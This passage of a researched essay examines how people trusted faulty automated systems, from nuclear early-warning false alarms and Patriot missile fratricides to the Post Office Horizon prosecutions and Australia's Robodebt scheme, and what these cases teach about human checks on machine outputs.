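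On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred despite a program installed to catch the error. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines. The officers' conference finished after about four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end the alert. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The correction lag from the first false display was nine days.

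Hart and Goldwater thought SAC had been prudent, because bombers needed time to escape an attack and starting their engines did not commit them to one of their own. Podvig sees no good reason for calling a higher-level conference about data that everybody believed to be false, or for sending crews to their aircraft on 6 June, when NORAD was already looking for a known fault. The officers' checklists had no option for distrusting the display, and he concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. His criticism is fair, but it concerns the officers' procedures more than their judgement, since they believed the sensors over the display while still carrying out steps designed for an attack.

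NORAD later changed the format of its test messages and installed a screen showing what it sent to the other posts. SAC's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Brown also told President Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause staff to ignore a real one.

### Did Stanislav Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

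Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) points out that relations with the West were very tense at the time. A computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. It classified them as an attack and automatically alerted the next headquarters.

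According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew tested the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. This picture was only partly independent, since it came from the same satellites as the alarm, but it let people look at the scene without the algorithm's interpretation. Petrov also reasoned that the United States was unlikely to attack without warning or with so few missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, so he reported a false alarm.

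Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars showed nothing. At first this was weak evidence, because the radars would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. Russia Matters reports that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches, and that programmers rewrote the software.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, although his judgement is popularly said to have prevented a nuclear war. His centre reported to the General Staff through the early-warning army and then the Air Defence Forces. The alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, and his assessment followed it. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, it could have asked the country's leaders for a "preliminary command", which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but would not have ordered a launch. Under Soviet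 procedure, commanders would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

Podvig therefore thinks that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely and that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false. An earlier incident supports his view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting official. The simulated attack, apparently from China, reached the General Staff as a real one. Officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody began preparing to retaliate.

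Chatham House gives Petrov more credit, arguing that he calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. The two views are compatible. Petrov made the right decision and corrected the error early, but there is no evidence that his superiors were ready to treat the alarm as real. Some doubt remains because hardly any Soviet documents are available and the account depends largely on memoirs and interviews. Nobody knows how the higher command would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack.

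### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its software classifies each object its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode an operator must order each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered many such missiles around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery sent a radio query to check whether the Tornado was friendly but received no answer, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The battery's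 crew also had only a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target, and fired in self-defence. According to the board, they were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

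On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that the software classified a false track as a ballistic missile. The battery had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution. According to Scharre, when the track appeared, headquarters told the crew to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at once, without anyone separately deciding to shoot.

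The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's identification equipment had performed poorly, that batteries had too little information from other radars and aircraft, and that the system's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a small error rate is dangerous. If the software recognised all nine missiles but also mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its thirteen alarms, or almost a third, would be false. An independent check that caught nine in ten of these mistakes, without rejecting any real missile, would cut that share to about 4 percent. The panel recommended giving operators more control, with better displays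 and training to support it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army, studied the incidents and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Tests long before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this did not become central to crew training. The Army came to teach crews to react quickly and trust the system, and Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to do both. Hawley also found that crews spent long periods watching a system that required no action, then had seconds to judge whether it was wrong. People are bad at this kind of work, and Hawley argued that rote drills do not prepare them for it. He concluded that a system is in practice autonomous if its operators lack the skill to question its decisions, however it is officially described.

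### Why some operators could doubt the alarm

Automation bias, which researchers have also produced in laboratories, only partly explains why some operators trusted the machine and others did not. The officers who doubted false warnings had better evidence, and most of them had more time.

The most useful evidence came from independent sensors whose data also travelled by an independent route. In June 1980, the same faulty equipment at NORAD produced the false displays at both SAC and the Pentagon, so matching counts would not have confirmed an attack. Readings that came directly from satellites and radars did provide an independent check. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable source. Their radio query could confirm that an aircraft was friendly, but a lack of reply could mean either an enemy aircraft or a broken transponder.

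Officers on nuclear watch also knew roughly what a real attack should look like. Petrov expected far more than five missiles, and the American officers expected a logical sequence. This knowledge has limits, because an enemy could attack in an unexpected way. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Patriot crews had less of this knowledge, since they had not trained for the conditions in Iraq.

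Doubt is also easier when a mistaken delay is not fatal. Soviet planners expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike, so their commanders could wait. SAC gained time by starting its bombers' engines, a step it could reverse. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed that waiting might kill them, and they could not recall a missile once they had fired it. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it would have been the wrong choice against a real anti-radiation missile.

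### What governments say about human decisions

In December 2024 the US Congress made it policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution encouraging nuclear-armed states to commit publicly to human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it.

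These commitments leave open how long people will have to decide. Podvig notes that since 2020 Russia's nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use when reliable data about a missile launch are received, and that a 2024 amendment extended this to mass launches of other air and space weapons. The wording may be meant mainly to deter, and he thinks the old Soviet procedure probably survives. But a state that launched on warning would no longer wait for explosions before responding, and that wait was the strongest safeguard in 1983.

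For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents that support decisions from planning campaigns to executing strikes. In February 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

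The quality of that involvement is already in dispute. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of them said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. No public inquiry with access to the records has settled the dispute.

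Even if a human approves every strike, the approval may add little protection. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but had no independent evidence to challenge the classification on their screen.

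## Horizon: a computer record believed over the people it accused

The Post Office, a company owned by the British state, had fifteen years to question Horizon, the accounting system in its branches, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question their screen. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that British courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015 because of the faulty software. The Post Office prosecuted most of these cases itself, as companies in England and Wales are allowed to do.

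Most of the accused were subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran a branch under contract, often inside their own shop. The contract made them liable for losses caused by their carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office held them liable for any unexplained shortfall. Horizon grew out of an abandoned project to pay welfare benefits by card. Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company whose British subsidiary had worked on that project, installed Horizon in branches from late 1999 and moved them to a new version, Horizon Online, in 2010.

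### From a £195 withdrawal to a debt

At the end of each trading period, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock in the branch and entered the totals. Horizon compared them with its own record of what should be there. The count was an independent check on that record because it did not rely on the software. A difference between the two could mean that someone had stolen money or made a mistake at the counter, or that Horizon's record was wrong.

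The High Court judge Peter Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) describes how a false gap could arise. In December 2011 a customer withdrew £195 at a branch run by a subpostmaster named Tank. The bank authorised the withdrawal, but Horizon failed to record the session. Several retries failed, as did the routine for recovering interrupted transactions. If the till had held £5,000 beforehand, the figures would have been as follows.

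| | Cash in the till | Cash according to Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| After the withdrawal | £4,805 | £5,000 |
| Apparent shortfall | | £195 |

Within two days, a Fujitsu engineer had read the logs and correctly noted that the customer's account should be right, but the branch would be short because Horizon had not recorded the session. Fujitsu still closed the incident with the root cause "General in Procedure", so anyone who later used those categories to count software faults would have missed this one.

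A subpostmaster with such a shortfall had to deal with it before the branch could start its next trading period. He could put in his own money or choose to "settle centrally", which turned the shortfall into a debt that the Post Office would ask him to pay. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, so he had to telephone a helpline. Post Office staff could cancel a false shortfall with an entry called a transaction correction, but they first had to recognise that it was false.

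Staff and subpostmasters often corrected Horizon's errors themselves, and this could hide the underlying fault. In 2015 a subpostmaster tried to transfer £8,000 from the Dalmellington branch to a smaller site. A screen that should have closed stayed open, and because someone pressed Enter three more times, Horizon recorded £32,000. Fujitsu then found 112 possible cases of the same fault, spanning five years. Staff or subpostmasters had corrected 108 of them at the time, and Fraser found no evidence that anyone had ultimately had to pay. But neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office realised there was a bug until late 2015, because each case looked exactly like a person entering a transfer twice.

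### What the branches and Fujitsu knew

Helpline calls could expose a fault that affected many branches at once. In February 2007 a software update made Horizon miscount cash that branches were sending back, and the service desk received 526 calls about it that month. Fujitsu withdrew the update overnight. Rarer faults were harder to spot, because each caller seemed to be the only one affected. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called for help 91 times in 2004 as his shortfalls grew. The Post Office sued him, and he went bankrupt after a judge concluded that Horizon must have been working properly. Many subpostmasters later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such trouble.

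Fujitsu's support engineers were better placed to see a pattern. They kept a record of each incident and a log of known errors, with symptoms and workarounds. In 2005 the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk reported a fault that could cause errors when staff moved money between tills. In February 2006 Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu engineer, wrote that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". As far as Fraser could tell, nobody shared this knowledge with subpostmasters. Without it, a subpostmaster at another branch had no reason to suspect that the same fault might have caused his shortfall.

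Even when a complaint reached the Post Office, staff could settle it without looking for a cause. Another bug made a balance left over from 2010 reappear in some branches' accounts a year later. The two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them. The Post Office wrote off the sums, including one false loss of £9,799.88, but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate, and the same false figures came back the following year. This time a branch's report reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and its engineers found the root cause within three days. The earlier write-offs were single-loop learning because they left the bug in place.

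Subpostmasters also suspected that someone outside their branches was changing their accounts. For years the Post Office denied that this was possible, but Fujitsu's staff could do it, and in 2010 they inserted a correction into at least one branch's accounts. In the original version of Horizon, they could also add entries that looked as if the branch had made them. Most such changes were probably honest repairs, but because staff could make them, a subpostmaster's user name beside an entry did not prove that the subpostmaster had made it. Yet prosecutors relied on Horizon's records to show what had happened in a branch.

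### How a complaint became evidence of theft

Subpostmasters complained repeatedly, so organisational silence cannot explain what happened next. The Post Office assumed from the start that Horizon was right, so a subpostmaster who blamed the software seemed to be making excuses, and one who could not explain a loss seemed to be hiding something. Each further shortfall a branch reported made its subpostmaster look more suspicious.

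The accounting rules could also lead subpostmasters to commit an offence over a shortfall that did not exist. A subpostmaster who could not afford to pay might declare that the missing cash was in the till so that the branch could open the next morning, which was false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double as she followed the helpline's instructions. Prosecutors later charged her with stealing £36,000, although the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft. They dropped the theft charge after she agreed to admit false accounting, repay the money and not blame Horizon. Her guilty plea added another case to the record in which nobody had proved a fault in the software.

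In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of theft after a trial in which her lawyers challenged Horizon directly. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. Two weeks before the trial he had written a note about a bug that made a discrepancy vanish from the branch's screen while it remained in the central accounts. The bug affected about 60 branches, but nobody told Misra's lawyers about it. After the verdict a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from attacking Horizon.

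Convictions like hers were poor evidence that the software worked. How far a conviction, C, should raise anyone's confidence in Horizon depends on the ratio

P(C | Horizon's record is right) / P(C | Horizon's record is wrong).

If a court trusts the record and the defendant cannot obtain the fault logs, an innocent person with a false shortfall may be almost as likely to be convicted as a thief. A conviction is then almost no evidence of whether Horizon's records were accurate. Hundreds of such convictions add little, because each rests on the same untested assumption that the record was correct.

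Horizon's reliability across all branches was weak evidence about the few with large unexplained losses. The Post Office's one reasonable argument was that the system worked well overall. It processed about six million transactions a day in some 12,000 branches, mostly correctly, and Jason Coyne, the expert for the subpostmasters who later sued, accepted that the version then in use was "relatively robust". Some subpostmasters surely did steal. But suppose that in one year theft causes large shortfalls in 12 of the 12,000 branches, and software errors cause them in another 12. Horizon is then free of large errors in 99.9 percent of branches, but an investigator who looks only at that figure will accuse all 24 subpostmasters with large shortfalls, including the 12 who are innocent.

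### Ismay, Second Sight and Clarke

Computer Weekly first published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, according to its article *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. In August 2010, as complaints spread, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He later told a public inquiry that his managing director had asked him to set out the reasons for confidence in the system. In the report, Ismay listed safeguards such as tamper-proof logs and said there were no "backdoors", meaning ways to change accounts from outside the branch. He advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. He also warned that any sign the company doubted its own system would halt prosecutions and raise questions about people already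 in prison, though an honest review might have needed to do both.

Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. The firm's interim report of July 2013 said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, and the Post Office publicised this finding. The report also revealed that two bugs had affected 76 branches, and criticised the Post Office for concentrating on recovering money instead of finding out why it was missing. Whether a problem was system-wide was an unhelpful test, because a fault that affects only fourteen branches can still ruin the people who run them.

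A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, sent the company written advice about Jenkins. Jenkins had known about bugs that he did not mention in his evidence to the courts. Clarke wrote that this omission destroyed Jenkins's credibility as an expert witness and put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. In a second advice that August, Clarke wrote that he had been told of an order to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults. Jenkins has since said that nobody properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

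The Post Office largely stopped bringing such prosecutions. Its lawyers also reviewed past cases and sent some defendants the Second Sight report, but not the advice about Jenkins. Misra's conviction had rested partly on his evidence, and she did not learn of the advice until it emerged during appeals in November 2020. The Post Office had also set up a mediation scheme for subpostmasters, but in March 2015 it closed the working group that oversaw the scheme, a day before a potentially damaging report was due, and dismissed Second Sight.

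### The presumption that a computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing the rule, and Parliament did so in 1999. Courts went back to an older presumption that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office had argued for the change.

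The journal, drawing on the barrister Paul Marshall, argues that the Law Commission relied on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. Horizon's bugs contradict both beliefs. The discrepancy described in Jenkins's note disappeared from the screen, and subpostmasters hit by the Dalmellington bug could see no sign that the software was at fault.

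In principle the prosecution still had to prove guilt, and the presumption that the computer was working properly no longer applied once a defendant produced evidence of a fault. But that evidence was in Fujitsu's logs. A defendant needed grounds for doubt to persuade a court to order disclosure of the logs, and had little chance of finding any without them. The Court of Appeal later held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that no loss had occurred.

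Restoring section 69 might not have been enough. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that a witness who knew how a computer was used could satisfy the section without being an expert, and accepted a store detective's evidence about shop tills. A Fujitsu employee could presumably have given similar evidence about Horizon. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Justice has acknowledged a similar limit, that no change to the rules of evidence would deal with a party that deliberately withholds evidence.

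In a call for evidence opened in January 2025, the ministry asked whether prosecutors should have to prove that software was working. It also asked whether the law should treat system-generated output differently from ordinary digital evidence such as text messages. Without that distinction, prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone in a large case. Hamilton supported reform, telling Computer Weekly in *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence to learn lesson* that the accused should not have to prove that a computer wasn't working. No decision appears to have followed by late 2026, and the presumption still stands.

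### What forced a correction

Alan Bates, a subpostmaster whose contract the Post Office ended in 2003, organised the campaign that brought Fujitsu's records into court. He and 554 others sued the Post Office as a group. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. After Fraser criticised its treatment of subpostmasters in a first judgment in March 2019, the Post Office tried and failed to have him removed from the case for bias.

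The court could order disclosure, and experts for both sides could read Fujitsu's incident records. They agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. The Post Office argued that many of the effects were "transient", because transaction corrections had later cancelled them. Fraser rejected this argument because the accounts had been wrong until someone intervened, and the corrections came from outside Horizon. In the High Court's judgment of 16 December, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), he held that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust, and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

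The parties had settled a few days earlier for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. The judgment still gave convicted subpostmasters evidence about Horizon that they had lacked at trial. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra. The complaint from Callendar Square dated from 2005 and the convictions had continued until 2015, so the correction lag was at least ten years, and longer for people already convicted.

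Many convicted sub-postmasters did not appeal, some because they no longer trusted any court. In January 2024 the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* drew millions of viewers, and that May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed qualifying convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual appeals. Scotland passed a similar law. Ministers accepted that a few guilty people might benefit. Some lawyers objected to politicians overturning verdicts, which courts normally do. But individual appeals would have taken years, and many of the records needed to tell the guilty from the innocent no longer existed.

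### The position in late 2026

The government had quashed 611 convictions under the 2024 Act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), which summarises a parliamentary committee's report. The main redress schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026, but 2,434 people had not received full redress, including 1,528 still waiting for an offer. Another 174 people had not answered official letters asking about their convictions. A lawyer for claimants suggested that many could not face such letters after what had happened to them. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing.

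The Act does not cover every case. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's help. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported criticism of how slowly the department was reviewing these prosecutions. The parliamentary committee also heard new evidence of problems in Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon.

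The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published Volume 1 of its final report on 8 July 2025. It covers the harm to victims and the handling of redress. Fifty-nine people told the inquiry that they had considered suicide, and Williams found a "real possibility" that the scandal had led 13 people to take their own lives. He also concluded that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" even though some senior and junior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors.

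That wording allows two explanations. Fujitsu held the technical records, so structural secrecy could have kept some Post Office managers from understanding the problem. Paula Vennells, the chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the inquiry that she had been too trusting and had no sense of a conspiracy. But ignorance cannot explain everything, because the Ismay report described the danger of an independent review and the Clarke advice told the company that its expert was unreliable.

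Williams left the question of blame to a later volume, which was still unpublished at the end of November 2026. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, citing a BBC report, says the volume is expected in early 2027. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* says police were then focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. Police had earlier aimed to send files to prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

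### Ordinary accounting software

Horizon used no machine learning. Fraser called its calculations "essentially arithmetical", and engineers could trace some of its faults to a single line of code. In 2010, for instance, Horizon could count the same pouch of cash twice if staff scanned it at two counters. The system was supposed to check whether the branch had already received the pouch, but the check searched under the wrong field name and never found a match. Fujitsu fixed the fault by correcting the field name.

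Engineers could explain Horizon's errors, but subpostmasters could not see those explanations. People accused on the basis of a computer record can therefore be unable to defend themselves even when experts understand the software, as also happened with welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan. Horizon's simplicity may even have made its records more convincing. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, described accounting as one of the "most mature applications" of computers in business, and many judges and jurors would have assumed that a computer could add up.

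A defendant accused on the basis of a machine learning model's output would face a further difficulty, because the model can run exactly as designed and still be wrong about a particular person, with no faulty line of code for an engineer to find. Evidence that the computer was operating properly would do little to show that its output was true. A court would need to know how often the model is wrong about people like the defendant, and to see evidence about the defendant that did not come from the model.

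## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system: taking the checking officer out

The Post Office had to persuade a court to convict a subpostmaster, but a welfare agency can raise a debt by letter and deduct it from the next payment. A wrong calculation can therefore take effect before anyone outside the agency has reviewed it. The main protection used to be an officer who checked the facts first. Michigan took officers out of many fraud cases in 2013, and Australia took them out of most debt reviews in 2016. In 2025 the British tax authority kept its staff but dropped their most useful check.

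The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits office Centrelink, used it to recover money from people who appeared to have earned more than they declared. A separate ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview.

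### What the officers had checked

In Australia a person's benefit each fortnight depends on what she earns in that fortnight, and she has to declare her earnings as she goes. The tax office holds the total that each employer reports paying her over the year. For years the Department of Human Services compared these totals with the earnings she had declared. A mismatch did not prove that the department had overpaid her, because she might have earned the money before or after her time on benefit.

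Compliance officers therefore investigated about 20,000 files each year, which the department chose for having the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this step.

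Under Robodebt, the department acted on the tax office's figure without asking the employer to confirm it. It sent the recipient a notice telling her to explain the discrepancy online. If she did not reply, could not supply acceptable details, or agreed that the annual figure was right, software divided the total evenly over the period the employer had given. The department then claimed back benefit for every fortnight in which, on this average, she had been paid too much. It could add a 10 percent penalty, send debt collectors and seize her tax refund.

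Before Robodebt, officers had sometimes used averages, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched her real earnings. Under Robodebt, the department used them automatically whenever it lacked better information, which it had stopped looking for itself.

The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, the same as the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. Its officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably contained most of the money owed.

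### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified version, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings makes no difference, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Someone who really earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would then receive

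500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

| | Real earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit due on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none claimed | none claimed |
| Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. She owes nothing, but with the penalty, the department would demand A$6,435.

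Suppose her neighbour actually earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed the full benefit for the same 13 fortnights and hid his wages. He would owe A$5,850. His employer also reported A$26,000, so any calculation based on the annual total would give the same result for both of them. Their payslips would show the difference, which is why officers used to ask employers for detailed records. The tax office's figure was independent of the department, but it measured earnings over a year, while the benefit legally depended on earnings in each fortnight.

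If the employer had stated that the job lasted only 13 fortnights, the software would have correctly assigned her A$2,000 in each of those and nothing afterwards. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Averaging can also miss an overpayment. Someone on full benefit who hides earnings of A$200 in one fortnight and earns nothing in the next has received A$50 too much, but averaging gives A$100 a fortnight, which produces no debt.

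### Who had to prove the debt

Like the Post Office, the department reversed the burden of proof by presuming a debt and leaving the recipient to disprove it. The earnings could be five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

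The department also made it hard to ask for help. Its staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told officers to direct recipients to the website. Many former recipients had moved house and never saw a letter. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it.

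In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, so it had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017, its own figures showed that 76 percent of the people processed online, 99,404 in all, had received such debts. Failing to reply was very weak evidence that a person owed money, because someone with an old address on file would not reply whether or not she had been overpaid.

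There is a reasonable argument for asking the recipient first, since she knows which jobs she had and already has to declare her earnings. But an unanswered letter doesn't prove a debt, especially when the department could have asked the employer, as it used to do routinely.

Staff who reviewed disputed debts also lost information. Luke Baker, a review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the Royal Commission that the debt team used to supply an explanation of each debt but no longer did. He said the way the debts arose seemed "bizarre or magical" (Bannister, *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*).

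### Five years of warnings

Officials raised concerns about Robodebt before it launched. The Department of Human Services set out the idea in a June 2014 minute that mentioned no legal obstacle, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In November, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly earnings. A policy adviser added that debts calculated from averages might be wrong. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Her colleague Jason Ryman shared her reservations but felt under pressure to move quickly.

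In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would assess income as before. The expected savings had hardly changed, and the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan itself had changed.

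After the full launch, staff told their managers that the debts were wrong. According to The Canberra Times, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and she retired in mid-2017 after nobody acted. Bannister reports that managers told staff "over and over" that the system was working as intended. Some public servants told the Royal Commission they had felt silenced, so organisational silence may have hidden some evidence. But enough people had spoken up that silence cannot explain why the scheme continued.

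Outside the department, newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts from December 2016, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister that month to explain the averaging error. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. In July 2017 Tyson Fawcett, the tax office's director of data management, learned how the department was using the office's data. He told the department to meet urgently or "cease and desist", according to The New Daily's *ATO passive in providing robodebt data* (2022).

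An independent investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, made matters worse. When he looked into Robodebt in early 2017, the Department of Social Services sent him a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who accepted averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. The department did not send him the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. When they sent it, officials told him that the process had since changed to let recipients correct the figures, although the plan had always included this. In April he reported that the system produced accurate debts from the available information, but he did not address legality.

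Ministers and officials used the Ombudsman's report to answer critics for more than two years. The Ombudsman should have been an outside check, but he relied on explanations from the departments he was investigating, and Department of Human Services staff contributed heavily to his report.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, did recognise that Robodebt was unlawful. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five rulings explaining why. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the Commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging for all or part of a debt.

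The Department of Human Services should have either accepted that averaging did not prove a debt and stopped using it, or referred the rulings to the Department of Social Services, which would decide whether to appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. Instead, its staff engaged in single-loop learning hundreds of times, recalculating the debts of the people who had won while continuing to average everyone else's earnings.

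Few people could have noticed the pattern from outside, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level benefit decisions. At a Senate hearing in May 2017, a tribunal official suggested this was partly because the tribunal heard such cases in private (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, *Question No. BE17-097*, 2017). A recipient preparing an appeal could not easily find out that others had already won on the same argument.

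In 2018 one of the rulings finally prompted the Department of Social Services to ask an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, then took the government to the Federal Court. In March 2019 government lawyers warned that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without other evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question.

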